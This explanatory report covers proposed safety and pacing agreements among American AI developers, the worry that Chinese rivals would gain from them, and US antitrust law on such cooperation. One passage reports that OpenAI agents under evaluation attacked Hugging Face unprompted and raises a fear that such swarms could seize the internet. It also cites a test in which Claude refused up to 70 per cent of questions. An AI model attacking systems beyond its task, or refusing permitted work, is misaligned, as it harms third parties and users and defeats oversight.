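# Safety agreements among American AI developers and the objection that foreign rivals would gain

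## What the agreements would do and what the objection says

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now owned by his rocket company, SpaceX. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

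Several American developers say they would like to agree with one another on safety. A safety agreement is an agreement between competing developers on testing, information sharing, safety thresholds, release timing or the pace of development. A company that accepts its terms is a signatory, and any company that does not, American or foreign, is an outsider. Antitrust law is one obstacle to such agreements, because it restricts what competitors may agree on. The other is that many people in Washington expect foreign outsiders, especially Chinese ones, to gain whatever the signatories give up.

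### Why rivals would want an agreement, and what it could contain

Suppose two developers finish comparable models in the same week, and thorough testing would take eight weeks for each. If both companies test for eight weeks, neither loses ground. If only one does, its rival has the better product on the market for those eight weeks, signs up the customers and spends their money on the next training run. Because each company can foresee this, it has a reason to test for less time than it would like, even if both companies would prefer that they both test carefully.

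Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and blames commercial incentives for it. He also thinks competition can push companies toward safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set a good example also gives everyone else a reason to race. An agreement would address the problem more directly, since no signatory would have to fear that the others were skipping the tests.

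The lightest agreements would barely delay the signatories, who could run the same tests on their models or warn one another about attacks and ways to defeat their safeguards. A safety threshold is more demanding because signatories fix in advance a level of dangerous capability, such as being able to give real help with building a biological weapon, at which each of them must add safeguards or stop. Under a release hold, they agree to wait between finishing a model and making it available to customers. Pacing, the most demanding term, means deliberately slowing the growth of model capability without stopping it, for instance by waiting some weeks before using each new model in the research on its successor.

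### The cooperation that already exists

American developers already cooperate in some of the lighter ways in this range. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

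In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual reliability, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The exercise showed that competitors can let each other test their products, but customers were already using all the models involved, so neither company had to delay a release.

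The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, has more signatories and more structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and puts an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to settle standards. None of the four layers sets a release date or a pace of development.

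### The proposal of September 2026

The idea of slowing down together predates the accord. In June, Felstead (2026) discussed an Anthropic Institute essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The institute, a research arm of Anthropic, said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent the companies from using that option.

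On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and turned the option into a plan. He gave two reasons for doing so then. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, under evaluation for their hacking skills, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could seize much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

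1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

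Only the second step needs a safety agreement between rivals. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and he wanted that support to be a narrow antitrust waiver. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. He argued that if slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the danger.

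Rivals responded quickly. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Those backing Amodei included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane added that these talks needed no antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report. This is consistent with Amodei's request, because the talks seem to have concerned cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown.

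Officials in Washington were much less receptive. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must keep its lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they build, but he too put staying ahead of China first. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, but Johnson's worry also applies, less strongly, to a slowdown, and Amodei shares it. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down too. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America restrained itself "absolutely correct".

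Beijing rejected the whole framing, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, collected blunter views from Chinese commentators. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that the American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. His suspicion mirrors the American one, which suggests that the third step would be hard.

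### What has happened since

By early December no exemption for pacing had become law, and the request for one had drawn opposition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption they sought as broad, so there is some dispute about how much they asked for. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) records a private lawsuit over alleged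 coordination among leading developers to slow progress, so the legal risk is already real, whatever the suit's merits.

Anthropic had no agreement to join, so it acted alone. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company paused general releases of new frontier models and set a new internal rule. When Anthropic trains a model more capable than its predecessors, staff must wait 14 days before using it to help develop later ones, except in safety work. Critics had some grounds to question the extent of this restraint. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid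 slowdown calls, group says* (2026) relayed one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Amodei's sequel, which appeared on the day of the announcement, also changes the proposal. In September, the second step was for companies to coordinate with one another. In the November restatement, democratic governments and industry "work together to govern the pace of AI", and most of the essay outlines a federal statute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its provisions, which include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and a power for regulators to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Such a law would avoid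 most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute need not make agreements with one another. The objection about China would remain, because an American statute does not bind developers there.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far beyond human ability a superintelligence could go. The federal approach remains largely voluntary. Several bipartisan bills would impose audits and testing, but Tam, in *United States*, noted in late November that Congress had passed none of them. On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met the accord's signatories and set deadlines: an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of December,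 and minimum standards for internal controls and a board committee's first compliance review by January 31, 2027.

### The objection in four premises

The replies of Trump, Johnson and Bessent are remarks more than arguments. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, comes closer to a full case. He thinks a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, meaning a model whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run it. Amodei's plan, he argues, endangers both. Spelled out, the objection needs four premises:

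1. **Burden.** A safety agreement costs its signatories time, money or capability.
2. **Escape.** Outsiders do not bear that cost.
3. **Conversion.** Outsiders turn the difference into customers or capability.
4. **Balance.** What outsiders gain in this way outweighs the safety that the agreement buys.

If all four premises hold, American developers should not make the agreement and the government should not help them make it. If any premise fails, the objection fails against that agreement, though it may succeed against another. The first premise is plainly true of a long release hold and barely true of an exchange of warnings about hackers. The second depends on who signs and on whether anyone can extend the terms to those who do not.

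Some defenders of AI safety argue that the burden on America would be small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set America back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race. If so, the fourth premise looks weak. But the estimate does not cover a pause, which the essay treats separately as something most advocates want only if it is mutual, and it cannot be assumed to apply to pacing.

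The more common reply is that American developers race mostly against one another. On this view, when one of them delays a model, its customers go to another American company, and fear of that company led the developer to shorten its tests. An agreement that binds all the leading American developers would then remove most of the pressure and leave foreign outsiders with little to gain. People who make this reply accept that signatories bear a burden that outsiders escape, but they deny the third premise, conversion. Even if the facts support that denial, it may answer only half of the premise.

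### Customers and capability

The third premise covers two different losses, of customers or of capability. Commercial free-riding occurs when an outsider gains customers or revenue because signatories hold back. Strategic free-riding occurs when an outsider gains relative capability, and so national power, for the same reason. Amodei addresses both when he promises that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His critics often fail to distinguish them.

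Chinese developers could gain from a delay to an American model even if every customer waited for it or moved to another American one, leaving no commercial free-riding. If they kept working at their old speed during the delay, they would end it closer to the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, if all the American developers waited and the Chinese ones lost no speed. The Chinese developers may well lose speed, however, since a developer that learns from the leaders has less to learn when they slow down. Whether this happens depends on how Chinese laboratories make progress, which can't be determined from figures on where American customers go.

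If most businesses do not need the best model available, as an opinion piece in The Daily Wire argues, Chinese companies could also take a large share of the market while remaining well behind at the frontier. The piece calls cheap, "good enough" AI the real Chinese threat. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, is mainly worried about the frontier and wants democracies to protect their lead in computing power. Restricting the sale of advanced chips might protect that lead, but it would not stop a business from downloading an existing Chinese model and running it on American hardware.

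The fourth premise also depends on which kind of gain is meant. For the country, losing some revenue is a small sacrifice for a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but losing a military advantage might not be. Revenue matters more directly to the signatories. A company that loses customers to an outsider has a reason to abandon the agreement, and its departure would give the remaining signatories the same reason.

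## How antitrust law treats agreements between rival AI developers

If one developer's departure can make a safety agreement collapse, the signatories will want terms that bind them, such as written commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving. Those terms would count against them in court because, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the features that would make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and show what it restrains. How much this matters depends on what the developers agree to do, because American antitrust law treats an agreement to use a common test very differently from an agreement to delay.

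### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove an agreement before a court considers whether the restraint is reasonable. The agreement need not be written or enforceable, and an understanding between rivals that each will hold back is enough.

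A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with a rival, so Anthropic's delay of pre-training in November was lawful as long as Anthropic decided on it alone. Google could lawfully have followed, even if it had concluded from Anthropic's delay that it could now wait too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the plaintiffs had described parallel conduct but nothing that suggested an agreement.

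Plaintiffs therefore look for extra evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the companies or conduct that would make no sense for one of them unless it expected the others to do the same. A pause could count as such conduct, because the developers' case for coordination is that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on September 18, four consumers are trying to prove from public statements that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) made an agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, all of it "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint presents his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were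 coordinating, but does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

The plaintiffs have one helpful precedent, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors. The distributors had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, addressed to each of them by name, and had then done what the chain asked. But those distributors changed their terms of business, whereas a developer that says the industry ought to slow down is only stating an opinion. The plaintiffs need to show a commitment to act on that opinion, and Google's run of new frontier models in October and November suggests that it had not made one.

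An older promise by OpenAI shows how a unilateral commitment can turn into an agreement. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that at this point the two companies might have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

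### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the result usually depends on which standard the court applies. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal regardless of their effects or the parties' motives. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, the division of markets and restrictions on output. The law firm Holland & Knight says a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output, since competitors would be limiting the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce.

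Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) sets out the usual order of proof. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, and the defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts occasionally shorten the inquiry to a "quick look" when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm.

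Plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases often fail at the first step because the defendants control too little of the market to harm competition. This is a problem for people who defend safety agreements by arguing that American developers race mostly against one another. If they are right, and an agreement binds all the leading American developers, customers waiting for a delayed model have few good alternatives, so the signatories have a great deal of market power. The signatories have a better defence in court if Chinese models are close substitutes, but the objection that foreign rivals would gain is then stronger. If a developer assured Congress that it had little to fear from Chinese competitors, plaintiffs would probably use that statement as evidence of the signatories' market power.

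Informal government approval would not give AI developers immunity from antitrust law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline by buying surplus supplies argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and acquiesced in it. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity. The government mediation between AI developers that Amodei has suggested would therefore help only if it came with some legal authority.

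### Restraints that serve a joint project

A restriction that would be illegal on its own can escape the per se rule if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers planned a shared building and promised not to sell some of each other's goods there. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason because each retailer would have been less willing to join the project if the other could undercut it next door.

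Two AI developers that test each other's unreleased models could rely on the same reasoning. They would need to promise not to copy what their engineers saw, and they might reasonably promise not to release the models until the tests were finished. A promise to wait another four months would be harder to defend, because the testing would not require it.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and thinks the doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophic risk, according to the French technology site Clubic. That seems right for a delay that makes joint safety work possible, but not for a promise to slow down that isn't part of any joint project.

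John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have made their legal position harder by the way they describe their aims. He told Clubic's readers, in effect, that competition economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output and only later what its makers hoped to achieve. The companies could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a by-product. Holland & Knight draw a similar contrast between promising to slow development together and promising to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The two promises differ in substance as well as wording, because the second contains no agreement about timing. A company that merely renamed its slowdown a research programme would therefore gain little, and its internal emails might reveal the renaming.

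### Safety as a defence

Safety alone is a weak defence because courts applying the rule of reason consider only effects on competition. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would encourage cheap and careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already assumed that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and that judges could not reopen the question for one industry.

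Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers and whom customers' choices do not protect. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court. The remaining difference is one of scale, which a judge might find persuasive, though a careful general counsel would not rely on it.

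Defendants do better if they can present safety as a benefit to competition. Buyers cannot easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a trustworthy common standard might help them choose and make more of them willing to buy. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient toward the ethical rules of learned professions, and *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a body of AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. To qualify for the rule of reason, such an ethical rule would have to come from a professional body, correct a market failure such as buyers' ignorance, and leave price and output alone. A six-month ban on releases would fail the last condition because it restricts output. The paper claims only that the argument is plausible enough to make in court. Even if a court accepted it, the rule of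 reason would then apply, and the defendants could still lose.

Lawrence also makes an argument of this type, that preventing a catastrophe increases output. It avoids the engineers' mistake, because sales lost to a disaster are a harm that antitrust law can recognise. But it would be hard to prove. The defendants would have to show how likely the disaster was and how much their delay reduced that likelihood, and experts' estimates of the likelihood differ by orders of magnitude.

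### Two agreements to hold back cleaner cars

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to make a product less safe or less clean than they could. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns that AI developers could face such a charge if they agreed to withhold safety measures, according to Clubic. Two cases of this kind involved carmakers that had begun by cooperating on a public problem.

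In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been working together on smog since the 1950s and had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing, by agreeing that none would install a new device before a set date. According to the complaint, they waited a model year longer than necessary to fit cars sold outside California with a device that captured crankcase fumes. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting the charges. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about them.

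In the European case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution. A car with a bigger tank of the solution can clean its exhaust more thoroughly. In July 2021 the European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and had assured one another that none would clean better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million, or roughly a billion dollars. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision to rest entirely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation, such as standardizing the tank's filler neck, raised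 no concern.

Neither case prohibits a common minimum. The carmakers got into trouble over an understanding that none of them would do better or move sooner than agreed. AI developers could run into the same problem by agreeing not to test more thoroughly than their shared protocol requires, or not to advertise their own stronger safeguards. A release hold also resembles the smog case because the companies agree on a date before which none may sell an improved product. The hold differs morally because the improvement it delays is greater capability, which brings more danger, but that may make no legal difference under the per se rule.

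European law also applies to American developers, and an exemption from Congress would not change that. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which corresponds to Section 1, covers foreign companies that do business in the EU and carries fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. It allows an exemption for agreements whose efficiency gains sufficiently offset the harm to competition, and they think careful design would bring most proposed forms of AI cooperation within the law.

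### Standards and exchanges of information

Competitors often set technical standards together, and courts generally judge this under the rule of reason. But every product standard is also an agreement not to make or sell products that fall short of it, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). In that case, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They cited safety, as AI developers would, and the Court refused them antitrust immunity. A standard carries less legal risk if experts set it by objective criteria, participation is open, and members cannot vote down a competitor.

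The rule of reason also applies to exchanges of information, and the legal risk depends on what is shared. In 2014 the antitrust agencies told companies that sharing technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such data differ from information about prices, output, costs, customers and strategic plans. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq that applies this distinction to AI, developers can fairly safely exchange reports of vulnerabilities, misuse and accidents, but discussing model capabilities, release dates or spending on training is riskier. Some warnings will contain both kinds of information. If one company tells another that its unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without help, it shares a safety concern but also reveals what a forthcoming product can do.

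### Three invented agreements

Suppose the four leading American developers write a common set of tests for whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Each runs the tests on its own models, publishes the scores and decides for itself how to respond. This is an agreement, but it restricts nobody's output, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the developers would probably win. They could still weaken their case by discussing launch dates at the meetings or by denying smaller companies access to the tests.

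Suppose the developers also agree on a safety threshold, under which no signatory may release a model that scores above a set level unless it has added safeguards of a stated strength. The agreement is now a product standard, and some models will reach customers later because of it. The developers would have a good argument for the rule of reason if an independent body set the threshold, any company could meet it by its own methods, and a company that met it could release at once. They would still have to explain how the threshold affects competition, and under *Professional Engineers*, they could not justify it only by saying that it saves lives. No lawyer could tell them with much confidence whether the agreement would be lawful.

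In the third agreement, the same developers promise to wait six months between finishing any frontier model and selling it, whatever the tests show. Because this agreement does nothing except restrict output, a court could well apply the per se rule and hear no evidence about biological weapons. The signatories' best chance would be to replace the release hold with a safety threshold, so that each model became available when it passed the tests.

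### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more elaborate arrangement in 2023. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. None of them would resume work or publish related research until they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

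The proposal comes in four versions, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the legal risk of each:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure but without any commitment. With no agreement, there is little risk.
2. Developers sign a contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause. Felstead considers the risk considerable, since they would be agreeing to curtail research and supply, which courts ordinarily condemn per se.
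3. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure, whether in its own model or in another developer's.
4. A statute or regulation requires the pauses. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

In the auditor version, separate contracts do not remove the antitrust problem, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work, and each company signs knowing that the others will. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion might support an argument for the rule of reason. He draws on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. The analogy is strained, since AI models reach the market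 without any agreement to pause. The NCAA also lost that case under the rule of reason.

Each step toward a pause that developers could trust raises their antitrust risk. A statute would remove that risk, and companies can legally lobby for one together because the Sherman Act does not apply to joint petitions to the government.

### What a lawsuit could cost

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission share civil enforcement, and the Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal agencies don't object. A private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages (three times the proven loss) plus legal fees. If ten million subscribers proved that an illegal agreement to delay a release had cost each of them $10, their $100 million loss would become a $300 million judgment. They could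 collect all of it from any one signatory, which could not make the others contribute.

Subscribers would find it hard to prove such a loss, since they would have to show what better model they would otherwise have had, and when. But defendants face a heavy burden before that question is decided. According to Clubic, a federal investigation of this sort has no fixed deadline, can run for years, and can require companies to hand over millions of pages of documents and preserve the devices of several hundred employees. A company may therefore decide against an agreement even if it expects to win.

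### Whether existing law is enough

This deterrent effect is the main reason some writers think the developers need more legal protection. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious in-house lawyers would block almost any significant contact between rival companies' staff unless they had guidance or a safe harbor. A safe harbor is a rule or official statement under which conduct that meets set conditions goes unchallenged or is treated more leniently. Felstead suspects that such fear explains why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and had kept them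 from discussing how to counter it.

Such testimony deserves some skepticism, because antitrust is a respectable excuse for a company that would rather not help its rivals. The Just Security article, whose authors helped to develop a bill on the subject, concedes that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. Still, the testimony is good evidence that lawyers are discouraging some conversations that would probably be legal.

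Several current and former officials quoted by Mondaq answer that no exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also thinks existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. OpenAI seems to agree about its own talks, since Chris Lehane said they needed no waiver and Altman declined to wait for one.

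Much of this disagreement is only apparent. Kanter defends joint security work and the sharing of threat information, which Felstead also expects to survive in court, but Kanter does not say that competitors may slow down together. He denies that they need to coordinate to make safe products, and Mondaq reports that he distinguishes threat sharing from an exemption that might shelter cartel-like conduct. Khan's point concerns a law against defective products, which gives a company no permission to make agreements with its rivals. Only Lawrence argues that existing doctrine protects an agreement whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe. Developers who want a shared test suite therefore mostly need reassurance that it is legal, but they probably have no legal right to agree to a six-month hold, and a friendly meeting at the Justice Department would not give them that right.

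The antitrust agencies could reassure developers by issuing guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns, and the most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that official guidance would be useful. One expert who also preferred guidance to an exemption objected to an answer the Chamber had offered, that existing principles suffice, because its wording seemed to invite agencies and courts to offset harm to competition with gains in safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also writes that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Just Security objects that agency statements would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under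 state law. *Buist* supports this objection, since the plaintiffs did not need anyone's permission to sue.

Existing antitrust law can also obstruct agreements that would reduce foreign gains. Developers might want to release a powerful model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies could not train on its outputs for a while. This would achieve little if another American developer were openly selling a comparable model, so several developers would have to act together, and Just Security warns that a court could treat their agreement as a restriction on output. The same problem could arise if several companies wanted to give the government more than the 30 days of pre-release access requested in a recent executive order. Each could offer 90 days on its own, but could not safely make the offer conditional on its rivals promising the same.

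## The research-venture law of 1984 and the SEMATECH consortium

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for competing technology companies before, largely because it feared a foreign rival. In the early 1980s that rival was Japan, whose chipmakers were rapidly taking world market share from American ones. Japanese manufacturers had cooperated in the late 1970s on projects in very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the packing of many thousands of transistors onto one chip. Flamm and Wang write in *SEMATECH Revisited* that people in both countries believed these projects had greatly improved the Japanese companies' technology. American companies that wanted to try something similar had to worry about antitrust suits for treble damages.

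Congress took more than two years to respond. A legislative history of the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* lists fourteen related bills, the earliest from 1982. A House subcommittee held three days of hearings in September 1983, and President Reagan signed the Act on October 11, 1984. The aims in its preamble include research, innovation, and the stimulation of trade.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* sets out the arguments for and against joint research. Supporters say it lets companies share the cost of work too expensive for any one of them and combine expertise that no single company has. Opponents say it dampens the competition on which innovation depends. Economists add an argument about spillovers, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) repeated to the antitrust agencies in 2026. A company that pays for research cannot keep all the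 benefit, because competitors learn from its publications, take its products apart and hire its staff. It therefore does less research than would be best for society, and a joint venture can correct this by spreading the cost among the companies that benefit.

### How the Act protects a joint venture

Under the 1984 law, which Congress later broadened and renamed the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, joint research remains subject to the antitrust laws. However, courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason and cannot condemn it per se. They must also consider worldwide capacity, where appropriate, when they define the market. Foreign competitors can therefore count in a venture's favour, since they make it harder for its members to dominate the market.

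A venture can also limit the damages it would owe if it lost an antitrust suit. To do so, it must notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its members, nature and objectives within 90 days of signing a written agreement. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the *Federal Register*. Once the notification takes effect, anyone who sues over conduct within its scope can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal fees. A proven loss of $100 million would then cost the members a little over $100 million instead of $300 million. The limit also covers claims by state attorneys general and under similar state laws. A plaintiff who sues frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay the defendants' costs.

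Notifying the agencies does not mean that they have approved the venture or certified it as lawful. They can still sue, and nobody can cite their response as evidence that the venture is legal. But unlike agency guidance, the Act binds private plaintiffs and state courts.

At least one AI organisation already uses this procedure. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, first notified the agencies in September 2020 and reports changes in its membership to keep its protection. The Act does not limit research ventures to Americans. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) lists two Chinese companies, Huawei and IEIT Systems, among the members added in one such filing, and records that four other companies based in China had left.

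### Production in 1993 and standards in 2004

The original Act covered joint research but not joint manufacturing. Congress added production in amendments that President Clinton signed on June 10, 1993 (Clinton 1993), but it attached conditions to the limit on damages. The venture's main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Every member, and every company that controls a member, must be American or come from a country whose law treats Americans as favourably as its own people in joint production ventures. If a production venture fails these conditions, courts still apply the rule of reason to it, but it remains exposed to treble damages.

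In 2004 Congress extended the protections to organisations that develop voluntary standards by consensus. Such an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those involved, and provide due process and a way to appeal. But the protections do not cover the companies that take part in its work. If steel conduit makers packed a standards meeting today, as they did in *Allied Tube*, the fire-safety association might owe only actual damages, while the manufacturers could still owe three times as much.

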